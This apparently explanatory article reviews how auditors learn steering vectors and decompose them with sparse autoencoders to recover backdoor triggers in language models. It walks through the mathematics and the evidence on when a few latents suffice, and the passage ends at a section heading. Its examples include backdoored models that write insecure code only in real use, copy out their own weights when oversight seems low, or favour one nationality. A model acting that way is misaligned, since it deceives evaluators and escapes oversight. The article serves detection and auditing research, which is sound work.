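# Steering language models through a few sparse-autoencoder latents, and reading backdoor triggers from the result

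## Steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and backdoor triggers

Trigger reconstruction is the task of finding out when a language model would misbehave, starting from a guess about what it would do. An auditor examining a model before release can usually list the behaviours to worry about, such as writing insecure code, but the circumstances that trigger them are harder to guess. A model might write secure code in every test and insecure code only when cues in its input suggest that it is in real use, and the auditor has no list of those cues.

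*Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, an August 2025 research report by Qin, Hua and colleagues, gives this case and two others: a model that copies out its own weights when oversight is low, and one that favours job applicants of one nationality. Knowing what the model does also doesn't settle whether it is at fault. A developer might want a model to copy out its weights when instructed, but be alarmed if it did so unprompted.

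*Eliciting bad contexts* states the problem more generally. A model behaves innocuously in some context A but would insert a vulnerability or lie in a related context B, and the task is to find B starting from A. An auditor can easily check a proposed B by running the model on it and looking at the output. Defining which B would count is harder, because jailbreaks (inputs engineered to defeat a model's training) also produce bad outputs but reveal little about how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it.

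Some methods for finding a backdoor's trigger first learn a vector that produces the backdoor behaviour when added to the model's internal activations. They then describe the vector using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into parts with readable labels, and search those labels for the trigger.

### The residual stream and steering vectors

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token the residual stream. Every layer reads from the residual stream through a linear map and adds its output back to it. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's embedding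 and the outputs of all earlier layers.

Because layers pass information by adding vectors to a shared stream, a researcher can add one too. Later layers will take it as input along with everything else, and it stays in the stream unless one of them removes it. The additive structure also means that rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So we have no reason to expect any single number in the vector to mean anything by itself, and a vector that produces insecure code looks to the auditor like several thousand arbitrary numbers.

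A steering vector is a vector that a researcher adds to a model's activations while it runs, in order to change its behaviour. If $h_t$ is the residual stream at token $t$ in the chosen layer, the intervention is

$$h'_t = h_t + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The model's weights do not change. The researcher chooses the layer, the strength and the tokens at which to add the vector.

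The most common way to get $v$ is to subtract. In Activation Addition, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises it, the researcher runs two contrasting prompts through the model, records the activations at one layer and takes the difference. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many such pairs. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, give a formula for this average, which in simpler notation is

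$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{+} - h_j^{-}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of multiple-choice questions, and $h_j^{+}$ and $h_j^{-}$ are the residual stream at the chosen layer, read at the token that answers question $j$. That token picks the answer that shows the behaviour in $h_j^{+}$ and the answer that does not in $h_j^{-}$. The result is a mean-difference vector. Subtracting cancels whatever the two versions of a question share, and averaging reduces the effect of details specific to individual questions.

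The subtraction isolates the concept only if the contrasting prompts don't differ systematically in other ways. If the positive prompts are also longer or use a different answer format, the vector will encode that difference as well as the concept. For this reason, *AutoLexSteer* (2026) treats the choice of contrasting prompts as a central problem in steering.

An auditor looking for a trigger has a worse difficulty, which is that the contrast of interest lies between prompts with the trigger and prompts without it. Nobody can write the first set without knowing the trigger already. The alternative is to learn the vector by optimisation. The researcher freezes the model, picks a text that the model should produce, and adjusts only the added vector until that text becomes likely. In the form that *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) gives, slightly simplified, the learned vector is

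$$v^{*} = \arg\min_{v}\;\sum_i\left(-\frac{1}{|a_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a_i|}\log p\left(a_{i,t}\mid a_{i,<t},\,h_i+v\right)\right).$$

For each prompt $i$, $a_i$ is the target text, $a_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token and $h_i$ denotes the activations that receive the vector. The inner sum adds up how improbable each target token is under steering, and gradient descent lowers this sum. That paper uses valid answers to reasoning problems as targets. For trigger reconstruction, the target is the suspect behaviour, and the objective does not include the trigger. Qin and colleagues fill in the start of the model's reply with this behaviour and optimise over harmless prompts.

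Researchers can also optimise steering vectors without a target. The MELBO method in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* trains vectors at an early layer to change the activations of later layers as much as possible, and the researcher then examines the resulting behaviour.

### Sparse autoencoders

Combinations of numbers in the residual stream may have meaning even if the individual numbers do not. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that an activation is a sum of independent features. Each feature has its own direction in the space, and the length along that direction gives the strength of the corresponding concept. There are more features than dimensions, but only a few are active at once. Under this hypothesis, anyone who can find the directions can describe an activation briefly in meaningful terms.

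A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find them. It is a network with one hidden layer that learns to copy activations through a bottleneck of an unusual kind: the hidden layer is much wider than the input, but almost all of it must be zero. With $x\in\mathbb{R}^n$ for the activation, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define the encoder and decoder as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

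The vector $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, where $M$ is far larger than $n$. In Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, $n$ is 4,096 and $M$ is either 8 or 32 times that (32,768 or 131,072).

A latent is one unit of this hidden layer. (Many papers say "feature". Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent" so as to keep what the SAE has learned apart from the concepts that the model is supposed to represent.) Each latent has an encoder part, which sets its activation $f_i(x)$, and a column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder direction. The reconstruction is then a weighted sum,

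$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

and the full set of decoder directions is the SAE's dictionary. An activation at the word "mango" might come out as 6 times a direction for fruit, plus 2.5 times a direction for recipes, plus some dozens of smaller terms.

Researchers usually take a latent's decoder direction $d_i$, rather than its encoder weights, as its meaning in the residual stream. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) explain why. The encoder is a detector, and weights that detect something well need not reflect only that thing. The decoder direction is what the latent contributes to the activation. It is also in the same space as steering vectors, so a multiple of $d_i$ is a steering vector, and steering along a latent means adding that multiple to the residual stream.

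The function $\sigma$ keeps the activations at or above zero. Early SAEs used a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and their training penalized the total size of the activations to push most of them down. TopK SAEs keep only the $K$ largest activations. JumpReLU SAEs, the kind in Gemma Scope, learn a positive threshold for each latent and set activations below it to zero. Non-negative activations fit the superposition picture, in which a concept is either absent or present to some degree.

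Sparsity has a mathematical job to do as well. With more directions than dimensions there are in general infinitely many ways to write the same activation as a weighted sum, and most of them would use thousands of latents at once. Training therefore trades accuracy against the number of latents in use. The Gemma Scope loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0,$$

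where $\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$ counts the non-zero entries and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one. That count, averaged over tokens, is the SAE's L0. For the Llama Scope SAEs it is about 50, so a typical activation uses some 50 latents out of tens of thousands. L0 describes activations on ordinary text. It does not give the number of latents that a researcher would need in order to bring about a particular behaviour.

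### How latents get their labels

Training gives each latent a direction but no label, and there are too many latents to label by hand, so language models do most of the labeling. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run a large body of text through the model and the SAE and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they show a second language model 40 of those passages, with the activating tokens marked, and ask what the passages have in common. The answer becomes the latent's label. A scoring model then uses the label to try to separate passages that activate the latent from passages that do not. For Llama Scope, He and colleagues use a shorter version. They give GPT-4o the 20 passages that activate a latent most strongly, and it writes a description and rates from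 1 to 5 how consistent the pattern is.

The choice of passages affects the label. Paulo and colleagues point out that labels based only on the most strongly activating passages tend to be precise but miss weaker cases, while labels based on passages from the whole range of activation strengths can be too broad to be useful. The labels on Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers look up latents, are based on strongly activating passages. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *SAEVerbalizer* that the reliability of these labels varies substantially.

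A latent label of this kind describes the inputs that activate the latent, not how adding its decoder direction changes the output, and the two can differ. Paulo and colleagues mention a latent that makes the model produce words related to reputation, though no simple description fits the text that activates it. Input labels suit an auditor looking for a trigger, because a trigger is a property of the input. But a steering vector is optimised for its effect on the output, and a latent that matters for the output may have a vague or irrelevant label.

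Jørgensen and Hansen instead label latents by matching them to the tags that people put on their own posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Meng and colleagues train a language model to describe a decoder direction without seeing any passages. Qin and colleagues use the ordinary automatic labels.

### Backdoors and their triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to computer vision, where an attacker adds altered examples to the training data so that the model links the trigger to an output the attacker chose but behaves normally on other inputs. Early backdoors in language models made classifiers give the wrong label when a certain rare word appeared. Models that write text allow a wider range of behaviours, and *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026)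 cites 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues in which the behaviour was writing vulnerable code.

The simplest trigger is a fixed string. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a harmless one, a nine-token Latin phrase that switches the model Gaperon-8B from English to French. A semantic trigger is a meaning, such as "the text is about fruit" or "the year is 2028", that can be expressed in many ways. Qin and colleagues and *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) call string triggers "syntactic", but other authors reserve that word for triggers based on a sentence's grammatical structure, so "string trigger" is less ambiguous. Triggers can also be compound. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* describes an attack that spreads several keys over different parts of a prompt and takes effect only when all of them are present.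 A semantic trigger can likewise require two topics at once.

Qin and colleagues study only semantic triggers, for two reasons. First, a model that misbehaves when it detects low oversight is a better stand-in for a flaw that arose by itself in training than a model that reacts to "abc123", a trigger somebody must have planted. Second, a semantic trigger may be easier to find. To react to fruit in general, a model probably has to compute somewhere that the text is about fruit, and one can search for that intermediate result. An SAE trained on ordinary text may well have a latent for fruit, but is much less likely to have one for an arbitrary string.

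Recovering string triggers is a separate research problem with its own tools. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), for example, ranks the tokens of the vocabulary by a statistic of the fine-tuned weights, without running the model or requiring any knowledge of the behaviour. In trigger reconstruction, as Qin and colleagues use the term, the auditor instead starts from the behaviour and tries to recover the trigger from it.

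### From the behaviour to a guessed trigger

Suppose that a model refuses to answer whenever a prompt has to do with fruit, and that the auditor knows only the wording of the refusal. The inference runs in five steps:

1. The auditor writes down the behaviour as a target text, here the refusal.
2. Optimisation over prompts that have nothing to do with fruit yields a steering vector that makes the model refuse them.
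3. The auditor describes the vector in SAE terms. Each latent receives a coordinate, a number for its share in the vector, and the auditor keeps the latents with the largest ones. Depending on the method, the coordinate is a coefficient that the optimisation learned directly, an activation that the encoder assigns to the vector, or the similarity between the vector and the latent's decoder direction.
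4. The auditor looks up the labels of those latents.
5. From labels such as "berries" and "harvests" the auditor guesses that the trigger is fruit.

The auditor can test directly whether the vector makes the model refuse on new prompts and whether prompts about fruit set off the refusal. The steps in between have no such test. If the labels in step 4 concern error messages and proper nouns, the auditor cannot tell from them whether the optimisation found a vector unrelated to the trigger, the dictionary has no latent for fruit, or the fruit latent has a poor label. Reading the largest coordinates makes sense only if a few latents that represent the trigger are enough to cause the behaviour, which Qin and colleagues state as an assumption of their method.

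## What the assumption says and what reading a trigger requires

Qin and colleagues state the assumption twice, in slightly different forms. When they introduce their method for building a steering vector from latents, they write that reading the largest coordinates depends on the trigger being "approximately steerable over few SAE latents". In their closing discussion, they assume that the true solution of the optimisation is "a sparse combination of trigger-related SAE latents" rather than a vector that resembles no latent.

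The first version of the assumption requires only that a few trigger latents can produce the behaviour, while the second requires that no other vector produces it better. A model could satisfy only the first. For example, pushing along a fruit latent might make the model refuse, while a vector unrelated to fruit makes it refuse more reliably. An optimiser would then find the unrelated vector.

### The assumption as a comparison of losses

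Write $L(v)$ for the loss that the optimisation lowers, $W$ for the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $z$ for a list of $M$ coefficients, so that $Wz$ is a steering vector made of latents. Now compare two minima at the same length $c$:

$$L_k(c)=\min_{\lVert z\rVert_0\le k,\;\lVert Wz\rVert_2=c} L(Wz), \qquad L_*(c)=\min_{\lVert v\rVert_2=c} L(v).$$

$L_k(c)$ is the lowest loss that any combination of at most $k$ latents can reach, and $L_*(c)$ is the lowest that any vector can reach. The lengths have to match because a longer vector can usually change the output more, so a vector in a poor direction could otherwise make up for it by being longer.

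The gap $L_k(c)-L_*(c)$ is never negative and never increases as $k$ grows. If the decoder directions span the space of a 4,096-dimensional model, the gap is zero by $k=4{,}096$, because any vector can be written as a combination of 4,096 independent directions. Some number of latents is always enough in that case, so the assumption is a substantive claim only for small $k$, perhaps ten or twenty, which is about as many labels as an auditor can make sense of together.

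A small gap is still not enough, because the few latents might represent refusal rather than the trigger. Let $T$ be the set of latents that represent the trigger, and let $L_k^T(c)$ be the minimum $L_k(c)$ when only latents in $T$ can have non-zero coefficients. The first version of the few-latent assumption requires $L_k^T(c)$ to be low enough for the model to produce the behaviour. The second version requires $L_k^T(c)\approx L_*(c)$.

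Nobody can compute $L_k(c)$ by brute force, since there are more than $10^{19}$ ways to choose even 4 latents out of 131,072. As a practical substitute, Qin and colleagues suggest taking a set of factual questions, picking the relevant latents by hand, and counting how often a learned but unreadable vector reaches a lower loss than the hand-picked combination. They leave this experiment to others.

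### Four conditions for reading a trigger

An auditor who wants to read the trigger off a steering vector needs all of the following:

1. The dictionary has latents for the trigger.
2. Steering along a few of these latents induces the behaviour.
3. The search ends at such a combination, and not at another vector with equal or lower loss.
4. The ranking puts these latents near the top, and their labels let a reader recognise the trigger.

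Any one of these can fail on its own. For example, the model that refuses when a prompt involves fruit may have a direction for fruit, and the search may find exactly that direction, but if the SAE has no latent near it, the labels will describe something else. Fine-tuning can cause this. Qin and colleagues built a "Banana" model by training Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas. The training changed all the linear layers, and they note that SAEs made for the original model may fit the new one less well.

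Alternatively, the dictionary may have a fruit latent, but pushing along it may not trigger the refusal, for example because the model checks for fruit at tokens that the intervention doesn't touch. Qin and colleagues did not test for this possibility in their factual-recall experiments, where they searched for a Mars latent behind the answer "Phobos and Deimos". So when the search finds no Mars latent, it may have missed one, or steering towards Mars may not produce that answer.

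The search can also fail when the dictionary contains a fruit latent that would work, because the optimiser minimises the loss, and another combination of latents may have an equal or lower loss. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple reason to expect ties: to a first approximation, adding any vector that the later layers map to zero to $v$ leaves the output unchanged. Finally, even if the search returns a clean combination that includes the fruit latent, the auditor may miss it because it is labelled "items in a list" or ranks thirtieth.

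A readable list of latents may not describe the trigger, either. The Banana model warns against bananas, and its trigger is a peanut allergy. When Qin and colleagues scored latents for their effect on the reply "I can't advise you to eat bananas", the labels near the top included food safety, dietary restrictions and gluten-free diets. When they switched to prompts about dietary restrictions, the top latents related to refusal, and peanuts appeared in neither list.

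Those latents fit the behaviour well enough. But steering along a refusal latent makes refusal more likely in almost any model, backdoored or not, so it does not show when the model refuses without steering. In the notation above, a latent outside $T$ can reach a low loss with $k=1$.

The toy backdoors make this distinction harder to draw because the reply "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" itself mentions fruit. A fruit latent could rank high because it helps the model write that word. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but they still recovered the fruit trigger after cutting the target text to "I won't answer".

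### Three kinds of coordinate

Which latents come out on top depends on which of the three kinds of coordinate the auditor ranks them by.

The learned coefficient is the entry $z_i$ when the optimiser works on $z$ directly. Qin and colleagues do this in the method they call supervised SAE-MELBO, which minimises

$$L(Wz)+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 ,$$

where $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Nothing keeps the coefficients positive, so the result can contain a negative amount of a latent, which the SAE itself never produces.

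The encoder activation is $f_i(v)$, which cannot be negative. The encoder learned from ordinary activations, though, and may misjudge a steering vector.

The similarity between $v$ and $d_i$ can be a cosine or an inner product. Qin and colleagues use this similarity for vectors learned without the SAE. Their attribution scores are also inner products with $d_i$, but they replace $v$ with the gradient of the loss before any steering. These scores therefore rank latents by the effect of very slight steering, which may differ from the effect of strong steering.

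If all decoder directions were at right angles, a latent's inner product with $v$ would equal its coefficient. In general, since $v=Wz$,

$$d_i^{\top}v = z_i+\sum_{j\ne i} z_j\,d_i^{\top}d_j ,$$

so the inner product mixes the latent's own coefficient with something from every latent that it overlaps. A good encoder has to cancel that interference. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that the vector that reads a feature must be nearly orthogonal to the directions in which the model writes the other features, and that this can turn it well away from the direction in which the model writes the feature itself. In the SAE of *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the average cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors is only 0.57.

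A small case shows how far the three can diverge. Suppose that two decoder directions have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, and that the steering vector is the first minus the second, which happens to have length 1. For an ideal encoder without a bias, the coordinates are:

| | Learned coefficient | Encoder activation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First latent | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second latent | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

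By learned coefficient or similarity, the second latent matters as much as the first. By encoder activation it is absent.

### Many ways to write one vector

A steering vector, like an activation, can be written with many different sets of coefficients when the dictionary has more latents than dimensions. In the larger SAEs of Llama Scope, $W$ turns 131,072 coefficients into 4,096 numbers, so $z$ can change in at least 126,976 independent directions without changing $Wz$ or the model's behaviour. The usual rule is again to choose a sparse set of coefficients.

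The rule works only if the dictionary's directions don't overlap too much. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) defines the mutual coherence $\mu$ as the largest absolute inner product between any two directions and relates it to whether a sparse description is unique. If two different descriptions of the same vector each used at most $k$ latents, their difference would be a combination of at most $2k$ latents that adds up to zero. When $\mu<1/(2k-1)$, the directions overlap too little for that to happen, so there is only one description with at most $k$ latents.

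For 131,072 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap among the roughly 8.6 billion pairs is about 0.10, and the condition holds up to $k=5$. A single pair of directions with a cosine of 0.5 reduces that to $k=1$. The condition is a worst-case guarantee, and sparse descriptions are often unique at much larger $k$. Garg and colleagues cite the classical result of compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. For a suitable matrix, minimising $\lVert z\rVert_1$ recovers every description with $k$ latents if the number of dimensions is at least some constant times $k\log(M/k)$.

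These results apply to a vector that is already given. In trigger reconstruction, the penalty also affects which vector the search returns, but it doesn't guarantee a sparse one. Consider vectors of length 1 that spread evenly over $k$ orthogonal latents. Each coefficient is $1/\sqrt{k}$, so $\lVert z\rVert_1=\sqrt{k}$. The penalty is $2\lambda$ for a vector over 4 latents and $20\lambda$ for a vector over 400. If the denser vector lowers the loss by more than $18\lambda$, the optimiser will still return it. The result therefore depends on $\lambda$, which Qin and colleagues set by hand and found particularly sensitive.

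The penalty also does not depend on what the latents mean. It is $\lambda$ for a vector along a single refusal latent and $1.41\lambda$ for an even mixture of a fruit latent and a snow latent. The penalty on its own would therefore favour the refusal latent even for a backdoor that needs both fruit and snow.

### Four latents against four hundred

The more latents an SAE has, the larger the dot products a reader should expect by chance, even between unit vectors. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a fixed vector and a random direction has mean zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016. If the SAE has 131,072 latents and we treat the decoder directions of all unrelated latents as random, the largest cosine will be near 0.07.

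Suppose first that the steering vector spreads evenly over 4 orthogonal latents. Its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt{4}=0.5$, seven times the chance maximum. When the auditor sorts the latents by similarity, these 4 rank far above the rest, and the auditor recovers the whole vector from them.

If the vector is instead spread evenly over 400 orthogonal latents, its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt{400}=0.05$, or 3.2 standard deviations above zero. About 1 in 1,500 random directions scores higher, so with this many latents, about 90 unrelated ones rank above the first that contributes to the vector. An auditor who reads only the top 50 labels will see only labels of unrelated latents.

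Learned coefficients would avoid the noise if the optimiser returned exactly those 400. But any ten of them account for only 2.5% of the vector's squared length, so a steering vector made from those ten would have a cosine of 0.16 with the original.

Assuming exact orthogonality makes the ranking look worse than it might be. If the 400 directions were random, small overlaps among them would scatter their cosines with the vector around 0.05, and about 40 would be above 0.07. The top ten would then be real contributors, but they would still account for only a few percent of the vector, so their labels could be accurate without explaining what the vector does.

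Real dictionaries differ from random ones. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that decoder directions fill the space unevenly and that latents which are active together lie close together, with mathematics and code forming a region of their own. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) notes that a dictionary can tolerate closely aligned directions as long as the latents are not active on the same input. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares released SAE decoders from five model families with random ones of the same shape and also finds a difference. It points out that a dead latent, one that never activates on the data, still has a decoder direction, so it can appear in a list of similarities.

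The figure of 0.07 is therefore a rough lower bound. A steering vector that points slightly towards code may be more similar to hundreds of code latents than chance would predict, and those latents would fill the top of the list even if the trigger is unrelated to code.

### Why a few latents might be enough

The theoretical case for sparsity starts from the superposition hypothesis, particularly its claim that features are directions (the linear representation hypothesis). Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this suits neural networks because most of their computation is linear, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature has its own direction.

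They also trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. The number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces can hold far more features. Features stored this way interfere with each other, which is tolerable as long as only a few are active together.

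If the later layers of a backdoored model detect fruit by reading one direction, then adding that direction gives them the same signal as a prompt about fruit, and one latent might be enough. But this requires the dictionary to contain that direction, and the later layers to respond to it without the other activity that a fruit prompt causes. Superposition alone supports neither claim. Garg and colleagues show that even reading features linearly takes more dimensions than storing them linearly. With $k$ features active at once, the number of dimensions must grow roughly with $k^2$ for linear reading, but need only grow with $k$ if the reading may be non-linear.

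*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the strongest theoretical reason to think that the dictionary will contain the direction. If activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, and those features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, then that set is essentially the only efficient dictionary. Any smaller dictionary that still reconstructs activations exactly must use at least twice as many latents for some inputs. By the paper's second theorem, SAEs that are too small to hold every feature recover the ones that are most common in the training data.

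They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had close matches in every larger SAE. This is encouraging for a trigger like fruit, but less so for one like "nobody is checking the output", which is much rarer in ordinary text.

Both theorems assume that features vary separately. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) make a similar assumption in *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*. Infinitely many autoencoders can fit the same activations equally well, and a sparsity constraint singles out the true concepts only under further conditions, including that no two concepts always change together. Their proof applies to an SAE variant that learns from differences between pairs of texts, and it requires that no more concepts vary than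 there are dimensions, so it offers no guarantee for ordinary SAEs.

### Why they might not be

Some concepts do not have a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are independent of each other or that never occur together. They found that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in circles.

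Two directions are enough to describe a circle, but both would have to be active at almost every point on it. The sparsity penalty instead favors many similar directions in the same plane, each active for a small part of the circle. A trigger such as "the year is 2028" might then correspond to one of many near-duplicate latents, and "the year is after 2027" to a range of neighboring ones.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend this to curved structures in general, such as those for colours, ages and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. An SAE could represent such a structure with one compact group of latents that are all active together, or with latents that each cover a small patch of it. They find that SAEs mix the two and spread the structure over more latents than necessary. They also suggest that steering with a single latent is often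 brittle because a straight push along one local direction takes the activation off the curve.

How much this matters depends on whether models use the points in between. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activation for a weekday around its circle at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. The output changed little near each day and rapidly between neighbouring days. Activations from natural text also clustered at the seven days. If models don't use the points in between, the weekdays behave more like seven separate features, and a trigger like "it is Tuesday" could still have a latent of its own. Engels and colleagues, however, had earlier interpreted the same circle as a continuous representation of time. Few other concepts have been examined this closely.

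A different problem arises when one concept includes another, as fruit includes mango. In feature splitting, a concept that has one latent in a small SAE has several narrower ones in a larger SAE, so that "mathematics" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a less visible variant, feature absorption. In one SAE for the model Gemma 2 2B, they found a latent that is active on words beginning with S, but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" represented its initial S instead. That latent's decoder direction contains a small part of the "starts with S" direction (cosine 0.12), and it is about five times as active on that word. When they removed this part, the latent no longer affected the model's spelling of "short".

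The cause is again the sparsity penalty. If "short" always implies "starts with S", one active latent that carries both meanings incurs a smaller penalty than two. Chanin and colleagues showed this in a toy model with four features and found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested.

An auditor can still read a trigger correctly when its feature is split across several latents. Suppose that ten latents for particular fruits each carry the general fruit direction and a direction of their own in equal parts. Their sum has a cosine of 0.95 with the fruit direction, and using it in place of a single fruit latent, at equal length, raises the penalty from $\lambda$ to only $1.35\lambda$. A search could easily return these ten latents instead of the single one, and the auditor would read "berries", "nuts" and "citrus" and correctly conclude that the trigger is fruit. For a trigger like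 "starts with S", the same kind of splitting would give the auditor a list of unrelated words.

Peng and colleagues add that such directions are not unique, even in theory. When mango always implies fruit, an SAE can subtract some of the fruit direction from the mango latent, make the fruit latent more active to compensate, and reconstruct every activation exactly as before. The similarity between a fruit vector and the mango latent could then be negative.

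Peng and colleagues are more hopeful than Chanin and colleagues about larger dictionaries. In their experiments, some broad latents got worse as the SAE grew but improved again at larger sizes, and SAEs with 65,000 or 131,000 latents recovered both broad and narrow features best. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active latents as the largest, which suggests that too strict a sparsity limit mainly caused it. The Llama Scope SAEs that Qin and colleagues used also have 131,072 latents, but Peng and colleagues worked with embeddings of whole texts, and the residual stream of a chat model may behave differently.

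## Evidence from taking known steering vectors apart

An auditor who has learned a steering vector for a suspect behaviour doesn't know which concepts it contains. Researchers have tested an easier case, using vectors whose effects they already know, such as making a model write angrily or translate into Spanish. They count the latents needed to rebuild each vector to see whether a few are enough.

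A rebuilt vector $\hat v=Wz$ can match the original $v$ in two ways. It can point in nearly the same direction (a good geometric fit), or it can change the model's behaviour as much as $v$ does (a preserved steering effect). These come apart because the loss responds strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $v$, then to a first approximation

$$L(\hat v)-L(v)\approx g^{\top}(\hat v-v).$$

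The geometric error weights every part of $\hat v-v$ equally, but only the part along $g$ changes the loss. The few-latent assumption is about the steering effect, so a close geometric fit is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to hold. A reconstruction with a cosine of 0.5 to the original leaves out three quarters of its squared length, but it may steer just as well if the missing part doesn't affect the loss. One with a cosine of 0.95 leaves out only about a tenth, but it may fail if that tenth contains the part that affects the loss.

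### Why the SAE's own encoder picks the wrong latents

The simplest way to get coordinates is to feed the vector to the SAE's encoder as if it were an activation. In 2024 Mayne and colleagues showed how badly this can go. They built a mean-difference vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from 290 pairs of multiple-choice answers at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B, the layer where it steered best. They then gave the encoder a vector of zeros for comparison. These are the latents that rank in the top five for either vector:

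| Latent | Activation, corrigibility vector | Activation, zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 15471 | not in top five | 11.84 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

A zero vector has no content, so all its activations come from the encoder's bias. The corrigibility vector gets four of the same five latents at almost the same strengths. Mayne and colleagues repeated the test with vectors for six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, and latents 4888 and 15603 came first and second every time. (The SAE came from the pretrained version of the model and the vectors from the instruction-tuned one. That might make a decomposition worse, but it can't explain why a vector of zeros gets the same latents.)

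Length is part of the explanation. Steering vectors are much shorter than activations, so the bias outweighs whatever the vector contributes. The natural remedy is to scale the vector up to the length of an ordinary activation, but this doesn't work either. To see why, write an activation as $h=m+s$, where $m$ is a default component that is present whatever the text and $s$ is specific to the text. With $w_i$ for latent $i$'s row of encoder weights and $b_i$ for its bias, the encoder computes

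$$w_i^{\top}h+b_i=(w_i^{\top}m+b_i)+w_i^{\top}s.$$

Training makes $w_i^{\top}m+b_i$ roughly zero. For latent 4888, $w_i^{\top}m$ is strongly negative, and the SAE has learned a large positive bias to offset it. A mean-difference vector is the difference between two average activations that both contain $m$, so $m$ cancels out. The encoder then computes $w_i^{\top}v+b_i$, with nothing to offset the bias. Scaling $v$ up enlarges the first term but doesn't restore $m$. A vector learned by optimisation should have the same problem, because it is added to activations that already contain $m$.

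The encoder also can't output negative numbers. Of the latents active on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts. For each of the seven behaviours, between 44 and 58 of the 100 latents with the largest differences were more active on the negative prompts. So about half of what a mean-difference vector does is push away from latents, and the encoder gives all of these an activation of zero.

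Some of the missing negative coefficients show up as positive activations on other latents. Latent 14004 is strongly active on the negative corrigibility prompts, so the steering vector pushes away from it. Its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of latent 3517. A vector that contains −1 times latent 14004's direction therefore has an inner product of +0.82 with latent 3517's, and the encoder activates latent 3517, even though it rarely activates on either kind of prompt. A reader would wrongly conclude that the vector adds whatever latent 3517 represents.

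Mayne and colleagues noticed this because they had both sets of prompts and could see which latents were active on them. An auditor with an optimised vector has no such prompts to compare. There may not be a single right interpretation, because the same vector could remove latent 14004 from an activation that contains it and add latent 3517 to one that doesn't. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the model would behave differently in these two cases.

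All of this evidence concerns encoder activations, which are only one kind of coordinate. The encoder could identify the wrong latents even if a vector were an exact sum of four of them, so its failure is not evidence against the few-latent assumption.

### Choosing decoder directions instead

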